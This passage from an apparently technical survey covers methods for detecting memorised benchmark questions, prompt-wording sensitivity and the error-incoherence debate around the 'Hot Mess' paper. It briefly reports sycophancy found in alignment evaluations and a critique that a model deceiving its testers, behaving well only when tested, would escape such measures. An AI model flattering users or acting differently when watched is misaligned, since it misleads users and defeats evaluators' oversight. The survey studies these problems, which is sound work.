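A second measure compares how often the agent uses the old and new names for each command when both are available. On simulated household tasks, a trained AgentLM model strongly preferred the old names, with a ratio of 15.5. On WebShop, where renaming did the most damage, the ratio was about 1, which indicates no preference and so conflicts with the first measure. One possible reason is that Gu and colleagues add 1 to both counts before dividing, so an agent that uses neither name also gets a ratio of 1.

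PIPE can also help developers decide when to stop training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over a set of recorded runs and tested it after each pass. On the database task, the score with the original names rose early in training while the scores with new names fell, and the gap narrowed only with further training. A developer who looked only at the original score could have stopped while the agent still depended on the old names.

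## Language models: detecting memorised test questions by altering them

Renaming an agent's commands tests whether it depends on wording from its training. Testers use the same idea on benchmarks, the public sets of questions used to compare language models. Much of these models' training data is web text, which often includes benchmark questions, sometimes with their answers. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in the training data. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers. Comparing its training and test scores will not expose this, because the test questions are no longer new data.

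Developers often don't disclose a model's training data, so testers can't search it for the test questions. Instead, they alter the questions and measure how much worse the answers become. A model that fails on reworded questions is unreliable whatever the reason, but its original score was inflated only if it had memorised the questions.

### The perturbation sensitivity hypothesis

The test relies on the prediction that performance should collapse after a small change to a question if the model has memorised the answer to that exact wording, but decline gradually as the changes grow if the model has learned to solve that type of problem. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) call this the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis.

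In one illustration, GPT-4o had to complete a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text with increasing amounts of noise in the prompt. Its performance dropped abruptly on the poem and gradually on the BBC text. The comparison uses only one pair of texts, and a poem and a news text differ in more than how often the model has seen them.

In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) could run a larger check because they used the Pythia models, whose training data is public. They took about 10,000 passages from that data, each 64 tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words). They gave the model the first 32 tokens and scored its continuation by the share of neighbouring token pairs from the true text that it reproduced. A passage counted as memorised if the score was above 0.5. When they replaced 30 of the 32 opening tokens, the score of the largest model, which has 12 billion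 parameters, fell by 0.6 on memorised passages and by 0.01 on the others.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks, partly because the same score defined the two groups. Scores in the second group started lower, so they could fall less, and those that started near zero could barely fall at all. All the passages came from the training data, so the comparison does not separate seen text from unseen text. Replacing 30 of 32 tokens is also a large change. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier findings on small changes conflict too. One study found that memorised text survives substantial editing, and another found that memorisation is fragile under slight changes.

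### Measuring the largest drop

Djiré and colleagues turn the hypothesis into a score for each question:

1. Make five altered versions of the question, each further from the original. For written instructions, a paraphrasing model rewords the text. For program code, the tester gives random names to more and more of the variables.
2. Ask the model for three answers to the original and three to each altered version.
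3. Average the model's performance at each level.
4. Subtract each average from the one before it. The largest drop is the sensitivity.

Suppose a tester uses four levels, with ten answers at each, and the accuracies are 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The drops are 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so the sensitivity is 0.6. A second question with accuracies of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 has the same total drop, but its largest single drop is only 0.3. The sensitivity therefore measures how abruptly accuracy declines, as the hypothesis requires.

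It also depends on how far apart the levels are. If the tester had used only the original and the strongest change, both questions would have scored 0.7. Djiré and colleagues order the paraphrases by their distance from the original, but ordering them does not space them evenly.

Random variation between answers also raises the score, because the method keeps the largest of several differences. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, however it is worded. With three answers at each of six levels, the largest drop still averages about 0.5. Djiré and colleagues reduced this problem by using a sampling setting that makes repeated answers more alike. They also ran the procedure three times and averaged the scores, but this does not remove the upward bias.

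Their formula measures performance by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's output into a reference answer. This could mislead when the model has to repair a program. A correct repair that keeps the new variable names will not match a reference that uses the old ones, unless the tester also renames the variables in the reference.

### Results for eight code models

Djiré and colleagues tested eight open models that write and analyse code, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, on 19 benchmarks. Higher numbers mean more abrupt drops.

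| Task | Usual sensitivity | Notable exception |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Below 0.4 | StarCoder on APPS, about 0.8 |
| Writing tests for a program | 0.4 to 0.7 | |
| Repairing a program | 0.5 to 0.8 | Defects4J, 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Detecting security flaws | 0.4 to 0.8 | CVEFixes, below 0.1 |
| Summarising code | Below 0.3 | |

The result for StarCoder is the best evidence for the method. StarCoder was much more sensitive on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, than on the other code-writing benchmarks. The paper lists APPS among StarCoder's training data, so the high score correctly indicated contamination. But the paper also lists CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, as training data, so the test seems to have detected one known case and missed another.

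The low scores on Defects4J and CVEFixes were more surprising, because researchers had often suspected that models had trained on both. Defects4J contains 854 bugs from real Java projects, and CVEFixes contains fixes for publicly recorded security flaws. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from them instead of memorising individual cases.

### High sensitivity without memorisation

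Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity can also come from a gap in knowledge. A model may understand a problem well enough to solve it in its usual form but not in a less familiar one.

This explanation fits much of the table better than memorisation does. All eight models were more sensitive when writing tests than when writing code, and their scores on the three test-writing benchmarks were strongly correlated (above 0.85). Writing tests may be harder than writing code, which is more likely than every model having memorised all three benchmarks. On harder tasks, models give more answers that are right only some of the time, so their scores are more likely to drop by chance.

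Comparing models on the same benchmark partly solves the problem, because the questions are then equally hard for all of them. StarCoder's score on APPS stands out, although a model can also stand out because it has learned less than the others. Newly written questions would provide a better baseline, since no model can have memorised them. The study included LBPP, a set of 161 Python problems that were new in July 2024, but its discussion of the results does not use LBPP as a baseline.

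### Low sensitivity on memorised questions

A low score also does not show that a model has not memorised a benchmark. Djiré and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to tolerate changes around a question that appears very often in its training data, and that this may explain the results on Defects4J and CVEFixes. They did not test this explanation.

Training data can also contain many variants of a question, so another paraphrase is hardly new. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, training on altered test questions can raise scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field.

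The change may also be too weak. Djiré and colleagues cite evidence that language models can cope with very noisy text, and they altered code only by renaming variables. If the model still recognises the question, it can answer correctly from memory.

Finally, the model may have no skill at the task. A model that calls every program vulnerable will give the same answer after any renaming, so its sensitivity is zero. The scores on CVEFixes could therefore reflect understanding, memorisation or a fixed guess.

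Other contamination tests have similar problems. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct. It argues that a negative result is hard to interpret unless the tester knows beforehand how likely the audit is to detect contamination.

A stricter test changes the question so that the correct answer changes too. A model that repeats the memorised answer will then be wrong. The robot models that reached for an object's old position failed in the same way. Djiré and colleagues leave changes to a question's meaning for future work.

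*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) changes the meaning of benchmark questions to test models that answer questions about images. The researchers deliberately contaminated models with benchmark questions. The models' scores rose on the original benchmark and fell on the altered one, even when the contamination consisted of paraphrases that shared few phrases with the originals. This is better evidence than most because the researchers knew which models were contaminated.

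### Neutral openings and an over-trained model

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, used a much gentler change. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems and compared the model after 3 and 10 passes through the data. The later version, which they call over-memorised, assigned much lower probability to the reference solutions to new problems than the earlier version did, but it solved slightly more of the problems.

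They then added short openings to the prompts that did not affect the problem or its answer, such as a remark that "we" will solve the problem together. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems that each version solved.

| Opening | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| "First, let's tackle this step by step together" | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| A promise to work through the problem "today" | 72.0 | 70.3 |
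| A statement that "we" understand the problem | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Praise for the question, then the same statement | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Average of the four openings | 74.1 | 72.4 |

The average loss was 1.5 percentage points after 3 passes and 4.0 after 10. The difference is in the expected direction but small. The GSM8K test set has about 1,300 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Using the same problems throughout makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The result also comes from a single pair of models.

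Neither version collapsed, and there was no reason to expect that they would, because the models had trained on other problems and so had not memorised the test answers. The openings seem to expose a model that depends too much on the exact form of its training examples.

This is useful because the over-trained version scored higher on the ordinary test. But on six other mathematics benchmarks, less similar to the training data, it averaged 58.1%, compared with 60.2% for the earlier version. Ruan and colleagues recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by combining accuracy on validation data with a limit on how improbable the reference solutions are under the model.

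### Variance between answers to the same question

A tester can also ask the same question several times without altering it and compare the answers. In the experiments by Ruan and colleagues, the over-trained model gave less varied answers. The CDD method flags a question as possibly contaminated when a model's sampled answers to it are unusually alike.

Models trained on test questions often still give varied answers. In *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026), researchers deliberately trained small models, with up to 410 million parameters, on GSM8K questions. After three passes of light training, CDD did no better than guessing because the models' answers still varied. Methods based on the probability the model assigns to the text did detect the contamination.

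Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, look for *high* variance instead. They are interested in models that have trained on variants of a test question but not on the question itself. They expect such a model to recall a memorised solution in some answers and to improvise in others. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample 50 answers to the unchanged question.
2. In each answer, find the 20 tokens that the model considered least probable. Add up the logarithms of their probabilities and divide by the length of the answer.
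3. Compute the variance of the 50 results. A high variance suggests contamination.

The formula for the variance of a mixture explains the idea. Suppose that the model recalls a solution in a share π of its answers, and that the results have mean μ₁ when it recalls and μ₂ when it improvises. If the variance within each group is σ², then

total variance = σ² + π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₂)²

With σ² = 0.04 and means that differ by 1, the total variance is 0.29 if the model recalls a solution half the time and 0.13 if it recalls it 10% of the time. If it always recalls the solution, the total variance is 0.04, the same as if it never does. DVD should therefore work best on partly memorised questions and miss fully memorised ones, which CDD is more likely to detect.

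Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write variants of questions from two benchmarks, Omni-MATH and SuperGPQA, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on these variants. They measured how well each method ranked contaminated questions above clean ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Across 16 combinations of model, benchmark and training method, DVD scored between 0.667 and 0.771, and CDD between 0.494 and 0.600.

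For the largest model, fully trained on the Omni-MATH variants, a method called Min-K%++ scored 0.681 and DVD scored 0.667. This is an exception to the paper's claim that DVD consistently beat all the other methods. Min-K%++ uses the probabilities the model assigns to the least likely tokens of the original answer. It did worse than guessing on SuperGPQA, so DVD is still the more dependable of the two.

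These scores are too low to tell reliably whether a particular question is contaminated. If the scores of clean and contaminated questions were normally distributed with equal spread, a method scoring 0.75 would find only about a quarter of the contaminated questions at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The length of the answers could also affect the variance. If the 20 least probable tokens add up to −60 in each of two answers, dividing by length gives −0.6 for an answer of 100 tokens and −0.2 for one of 300. A question with both short and long solutions may therefore have a high variance without any contamination. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that DVD is sensitive to length and that questions with several valid approaches raise the variance, so testers need to adjust its scores before comparing tasks.

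Some of their variants also contain new numbers, so they need a new calculation. Training on such a variant is much like practising on similar problems, so it is debatable whether a higher score afterwards overstates the model's ability.

### GSM-Symbolic and GSM1k

Two benchmarks from 2024 brought wide attention to the problem. GSM1k tests models on newly written problems in the style of GSM8K, so it needs no assumption about how altering a question affects a memorised answer.

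In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) instead changed the names and numbers in 100 existing GSM8K problems to make 50 versions of the set. They reported that scores varied noticeably between versions, fell when the numbers changed, and dropped by up to 65% when they added irrelevant information. They found that the difference from the original scores was statistically significant for nearly all the models, but not for GPT-4o or Llama3-8B.

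Their test found significance too easily because it compared the average of the 50 new scores with the original score as though the original score were exact. Suppose a model solves 80 of the original problems and averages 76 on the new versions, with a standard deviation of 3 between versions. The average has a standard error of only 0.42, so the gap of 4 is more than nine standard errors. But the original problems are only one version too. If they were no different from the others, a score 4 points above the average would be only 1.3 standard deviations from it, which is unremarkable.

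Ivanova and colleagues made a related objection in 2025, arguing that the comparison needs a two-sample test because it involves two data sets. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* also uses the study to show how to analyse such results more carefully. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that extensive statistical testing would add little to its main focus.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison for 20 models with a more suitable statistical method. When it tested each model separately, 8 showed a significant effect. It then tried four other prompt formats on those 8 models, and 5 showed no significant effect with any of them. Some models did do worse on the altered problems, but in most of these cases the result depended on the prompt format.

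The drops that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported were in models from 2024 or earlier, so they are not evidence about current ones. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* retests their claims on frontier models from 2026 and reports finding no earlier follow-up that explicitly showed the claims no longer held.

### Hubble: models with known contamination

Most of these studies either use models whose training data is unknown or contaminate models in a short extra round of training. *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with open models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch in pairs. Both models in a pair trained on the same ordinary text, but one also trained on added passages, including questions from benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers randomly chose whether each question appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

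A tester could run the algorithm of Djiré and colleagues on these questions and check whether sensitivity rises with the number of copies. Questions with no copies would give the false-alarm rate. By running the same questions on the model without added passages, the tester could see which are sensitive to rewording for other reasons. The tester could also use the questions with 256 copies to check the suggestion that heavy repetition makes a memorised answer *less* sensitive.

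Existing detection methods struggle when the training data contains few copies of a question. On MMLU, Min-K%++ scored 0.58 for questions that the largest model had seen once, 0.73 for four copies and 0.94 for 16, where guessing scores 0.5. Yet a single copy raised accuracy on three other benchmarks in models trained on less text. Contamination may therefore inflate a score even when there are too few copies for these methods to detect it reliably.

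Two results from Wei and colleagues support the prediction that memorised answers fail when the question changes, though the study did not test the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis directly. The first comes from WinoGrande, a benchmark in which the model has to work out which of two things a word in a sentence refers to. Many of its questions come in pairs that differ slightly, for example "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence with "small". Models that had trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on entirely new questions. The second result is that the more copies of a multiple-choice question a model had seen, the worse it did on the same question in fill-in form.

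In a further experiment, Hubble models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions failed to answer the originals. This seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that training on variants inflates benchmark scores, but the timing may explain the difference. Liang and colleagues trained on the variants last, while the paraphrases were scattered throughout the Hubble models' training. In a separate Hubble experiment, models forgot passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training and memorised more of those that appeared only in the last quarter.

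*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) used Hubble as ground truth for estimating what a contaminated model would have scored without contamination. Its corrected scores were much closer to the true scores than the uncorrected ones were, though it studied only exact copies. Nobody appears to have run DVD or the test by Djiré and colleagues on the Hubble models yet.

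## Language models: rephrased prompts and repeated runs

Rewording a question can also show how much a model's answers depend on phrasing, whether or not the model has memorised the question. But the wording may not be the reason two versions get different answers, because a model can also give different answers to an unchanged prompt. To measure the effect of wording alone, a tester can make the model always pick the most probable next word, or run each version of the prompt several times.

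### Prompt formatting and rigid scoring

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changing capitals to lowercase or altering the spaces between parts of a prompt could change the responses dramatically. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

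Hua and colleagues argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. For multiple-choice questions, testers often compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options and treat the most probable one as its choice, instead of reading the model's answer. For open questions, a simple program looks for the answer in a fixed format. Either method can mark a correct answer as wrong because it came in an unexpected form.

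To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates changed the instructions and the labels of the options but not the questions. The models always picked the most probable next word, so their answers did not vary by chance. The researchers scored the results both with the usual methods and with a judge, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each answer with the correct one.

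On ARC-Challenge, the usual scoring gave Gemma-2 an accuracy between 25% and 90%, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Guessing between four options would score 25%, so with the worst template the usual scoring probably failed to pick up the model's answers at all. With the judge, Gemma-2's average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. It may be a slip for 1.7.)

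The ranking of models also became more stable. The table shows the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates. A value of 1 means the ranking was the same under every template. Two rankings that differ only by a swap of neighbouring models have a correlation of 0.8.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
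| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The usual scoring program for one mathematics benchmark recognises different ways of writing the same expression, and there the correlation across all seven models was 0.96 with either scoring method. This suggests that rigid scoring caused the problem elsewhere, and that a careful program can do as well as a judge. Older reports of extreme sensitivity to formatting are therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked the scoring.

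The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was also one of the seven models, which might have biased the results. On ARC-Challenge, however, a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same scores, and human annotators agreed closely with the judge's verdicts.

### Stable averages can hide unstable answers

The judge did not remove all the sensitivity. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ranking of the four open models still varied considerably between templates. The human annotators' verdicts on individual answers also suggest that some sensitivity remained.

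For each benchmark, the annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The share of questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. On nearly half the GPQA questions, then, whether Gemma-2 answered correctly depended on the template. This seems to be evidence against Hua and colleagues' conclusion that wording has little effect, though they take the figures as further support for it.

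Average accuracy can stay steady even when many individual answers change between templates. Suppose that on a 100-question test, 52 of a model's answers never change between right and wrong. On each of the other 48, every template has an independent 50% chance of producing the right answer. Overall accuracy will then vary between templates with a standard deviation of only about 3.5 percentage points, because most of the changes cancel out. A tester who wants to know whether individual answers are reliable therefore has to compare them question by question.

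The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer benchmark by Romanou and colleagues (2026), in which rewordings that kept the meaning lowered accuracy by 12% in the worst case. This suggests that better scoring has not eliminated the problem.

### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Cox and colleagues measure both disturbances at once. They write several paraphrases of a question, sample several answers to each, and split the variation in the answers into two parts:

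total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the averages of the wordings

The answers are text, so the method converts each one into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for answers that have similar meanings. It then calculates the variance of each number across answers and adds up these variances. The prompt sensitivity ratio is the share of this total that comes from differences between prompt wordings.

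Even a model whose answers did not depend on wording would have a ratio above zero, because averages of a few random answers differ by chance. The average of n answers has 1/n of the variance of a single answer, so the model's expected ratio is about 1/n. With six answers to each wording, this baseline is 16.7%.

Cox and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the version trained further for chat. With two wordings of each question and six answers to each wording, the ratios on trivia questions were 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, they were 25.5% and 32.1%. All four are well above the baseline. With six wordings and only two answers to each, the baseline rose to 50% and the ratios were between 52.8% and 54.6%, so too few repeats can make the effect of wording almost impossible to detect.

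They suggest that chat training may make a model overfit to particular wordings. This is possible, but the evidence comes from one pair of small models from 2023. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, in which case a good model should change its answer.

Cox and colleagues found that varying the wording made total variance better at predicting which answers were wrong. They scored it by the probability that a wrong answer has a higher variance than a right one. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, the score was 0.835 with 12 answers to one wording and 0.874 with three answers to each of four wordings. On Natural Questions, it was 0.692 with 12 answers to one wording and 0.720 with two answers to each of six wordings.

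Rewording gave a better warning from the same total of 12 answers, and it did not lower accuracy. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, also improved the warning but made the answers less accurate.

### Rewording alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by being honest and not flattering its users. If an evaluation uses only one wording of a prompt, a tester cannot tell whether a bad result reflects a general tendency or a reaction to that wording.

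Rewording prompts has so far given inconsistent results. Tests on 14 models in mid-2026 applied 26 rewordings to prompts from three evaluations, which measured honesty, attempts to persuade and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The rewordings ranged from typing errors to changes of tone. Their effects showed no clear pattern across models or evaluations. More capable models were not generally more stable, and larger changes to the prompt did not generally have larger effects.

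These tests were too small to rule out such patterns. The honesty and persuasion evaluations each used two prompts and ran each rewording only four times. If a model behaves badly in half of all runs, the measured rate over eight runs has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so chance could hide a substantial effect.

The tests included a sensible control, running the original prompt 20 times to see how much the results varied without rewording. In the sycophancy evaluation, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than this variation. Presenting a situation as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy. The effect was smaller in more capable models, although a few weak models accounted for much of that trend.

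### Error incoherence

Hägele and colleagues use repeated runs to study how models fail. They want to know whether a model's errors are consistent, as they would be if it pursued a wrong goal, or whether it makes different mistakes each time. They split the error on each question into squared bias and variance, and define

error incoherence = total variance / total error

with both totals taken over all the questions. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same errors in every run, and a value near 1 means that almost all its errors are inconsistent.

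The variance here comes from running one trained model repeatedly, so anything that training has firmly fixed in the model counts as bias. A model that has memorised a wrong answer from its training data and gives it every time has overfitted, but its variance between runs is zero.

For example, if a question has four options and the first is correct, the correct answer is the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), and the model's choice in each run is a vector of the same form with a 1 for the chosen option. The error of a run is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

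Suppose that a model picks the right option in 40% of runs and each wrong option in 20%. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so

squared bias = 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.48

variance = 0.4 × 0.6 + 3 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.72

The total error is 1.2, and the incoherence is 0.72/1.2 = 0.6. The table compares this model with three others.

| Model's answers | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
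|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 40% right, 20% each wrong option | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Random guessing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% right, 10% one wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A tester who looked only at variance would flag the model that is right 40% of the time and miss the one that is always wrong. Incoherence is no better a guide to quality, because the most accurate model in the table has the highest incoherence. It measures what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

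Incoherence also depends on the error measure. Hägele and colleagues mainly use cross-entropy, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If each run gives a single letter, the other options have probability zero and the logarithm is infinite, so they replace zero with 10⁻¹². The model that is right 40% of the time then has an incoherence above 0.99, compared with 0.6 under squared error. They report similar trends under both measures, so the trends deserve more weight than the values themselves.

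### Semantic entropy

Without the correct answers, a tester cannot calculate bias and can measure only how much the answers vary. A common measure is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2022 and Cox and colleagues use for comparison. The tester samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy from each group's share of the answers. The formula is the one Grosse and colleagues used for predicted classes, but with natural logarithms.

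Suppose a model answers a question ten times, saying "USA" three times, "the United States" three times and "Canada" four times. Treating each wording as a different answer gives an entropy of 1.09. Grouping "USA" with "the United States" gives 0.67, which is more sensible because the model named only two countries.

If all ten answers are "Canada", the semantic entropy is 0, even if the right answer is the United States. Like variance, semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time.

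In experiments by Cox and colleagues with GPT-3.5, semantic entropy computed from 12 answers to one wording scored 0.801 on trivia questions but only 0.611 on Natural Questions. Guessing scores 0.5. Spreading the 12 answers over several wordings raised the scores to as much as 0.831 and 0.633. Rewording helps when an error depends on the phrasing of the question. If the model gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, the entropy is still 0.

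### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 in the summer of 2025. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The tests included GPQA, MMLU, multiple-choice questions about safety, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

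On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers included example questions in the prompt and did three runs with each of ten different sets of examples. The reported incoherence on these benchmarks therefore combines the effect of changing the examples with the effect of chance.

On SWE-bench, a program written by the model either passes or fails each of a task's tests. If a test passes with probability p, its error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is p. A test that passes in 27 of 30 runs has an incoherence of 0.9, and one that passes in 3 of 30 has 0.1. Over many tests, incoherence is roughly the probability that a failed test would pass if the model tried the task again.

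The main result is that errors became more inconsistent as reasoning became longer. Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, or by the number of actions on SWE-bench, and found that incoherence rose with length for every model and task. In a later blog post, they say their most robust finding is that variance dominates on long tasks.

Difficulty explains at least part of the rise, because models reason longer on harder questions. Suppose a model always gets nine of ten easy questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth. Its incoherence on these questions is 0. If it answers each of ten hard questions correctly half the time and otherwise picks the same wrong option, its incoherence on those is 0.5. One would expect such inconsistency from a model at the limit of its ability.

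Mistakes in the answer key could add to the contrast. The analysis assumes the key is correct, so a model that consistently gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key appears to have a large bias. Such questions would matter most in the easy groups, where the model makes few other errors.

To remove the effect of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was substantially higher for the longer runs. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

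This is better evidence, but *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers a different explanation. A long argument can justify more of the options than a short one, which may be able to justify only one or two. The questions themselves would then make longer runs end in more varied answers, whichever model answered them.

This explanation is consistent with the algebra. When each run gives a single option, the squared error on a question depends only on accuracy. If accuracy is equal in the two halves, one half can have higher variance only if its wrong answers are spread more evenly over the wrong options. The explanation applies less directly to SWE-bench, where a test can only pass or fail.

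Another experiment suggests that longer reasoning does not by itself make errors inconsistent. A setting that lets models reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may therefore be a sign, rather than the cause, of reasoning that has gone wrong.

Averaging several runs reduces the inconsistency, as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues sampled 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same. For the model that is right 40% of the time, averaging 32 runs would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.0225 and the incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.04. Averaging would not help the model that always picks the same wrong option. Hägele and colleagues note that it is also of limited use to an agent that takes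 actions it cannot undo.

For open-ended safety questions, the researchers had no correct answer to compare against, so they measured only how much the answers varied in meaning. This variance also generally rose with the length of the reasoning. In one multiple-choice example about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every run. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it is not typical.

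### Larger models

The effect of model size on error consistency varied with question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues ran Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 MMLU questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although this second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed broadly the same pattern, except that Llama 3's errors on the hardest MMLU questions did not become less consistent.

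A larger model can be more incoherent than a small one and still make fewer errors. Suppose that the small model answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time and the larger one 50% of the time, and that both always pick the same wrong option otherwise. The total error falls from 1.8 to 1.0, but incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.5 because correct answers have replaced some of the consistent mistakes.

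Two other results in the paper suggest more clearly that more capable systems are more incoherent, but they measure different things. In the first, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance. The models always picked the most probable next symbol, so repeating a run would have given the same result, and the variance came from using 4,096 starting points.

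The second is a survey in which five people ranked 60 models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Coherence here meant how well a single set of goals explains an entity's behaviour, which has little to do with whether a model gives the same wrong answer twice. With only 11 raters, the survey is also weak evidence even of people's opinions.

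### Criticism and replies

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the technical definition of incoherence differs greatly from the ordinary meaning, and that the paper's conclusions depend on confusing the two. RobertM also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best and cannot support predictions about superintelligent systems.

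One of its examples is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which almost never makes a mistake but has an incoherence very close to 1. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an incoherence of 0. Both examples are correct, and they show why incoherence is misleading when quoted without the total error.

The researchers accepted part of the criticism. In one reply to RobertM, they conceded that the word "coherence" caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". They also listed properties that the paper did not measure, such as whether the errors within a single run are consistent with one another. The ICLR 2026 listing of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", while the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". The revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error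 incoherence as inconsistent.

A second reply defends the paper's central idea by arguing that developers already work hard to reduce total error, so the open question is what the remaining errors will look like. It adds that a model whose mistakes differ from run to run is less likely to pursue a harmful goal across many copies and over a long time. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that errors on science questions and programming tasks resemble those of a much more capable system acting in the world, and the paper has little direct evidence for this.

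Other critics question whether the variance measures a single thing. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that it combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. A commenter on RobertM's post adds that variation can be deliberate, since the best strategy in some games is to move at random. Whether the measure would count this as error depends on the target. A player who wins every game with different moves has no variance if the tester scores only the result, but high variance if the tester expects one move.

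RobertM also complains that the paper leaves out models that deceive their testers. According to the second reply, such a model would show up as bias because it would consistently produce an unwanted outcome. That is true only if the outcome occurs during the test. A model that behaves well in every test run adds nothing to the measured bias or variance. Similarly, 30 runs will usually miss a failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

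## Where noise fails to stand in for fresh data

A noise test replaces new data with altered versions of old cases, or with repeated runs of one model. This works if the altered cases resemble those the model will be used on, and if the draws are independent. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2025) explains that a fixed model's errors on new examples are independent draws from one distribution, so their average approaches the model's true error as the number of examples grows. This does not hold for errors on the training examples, or on validation data that a developer has used to tune settings.

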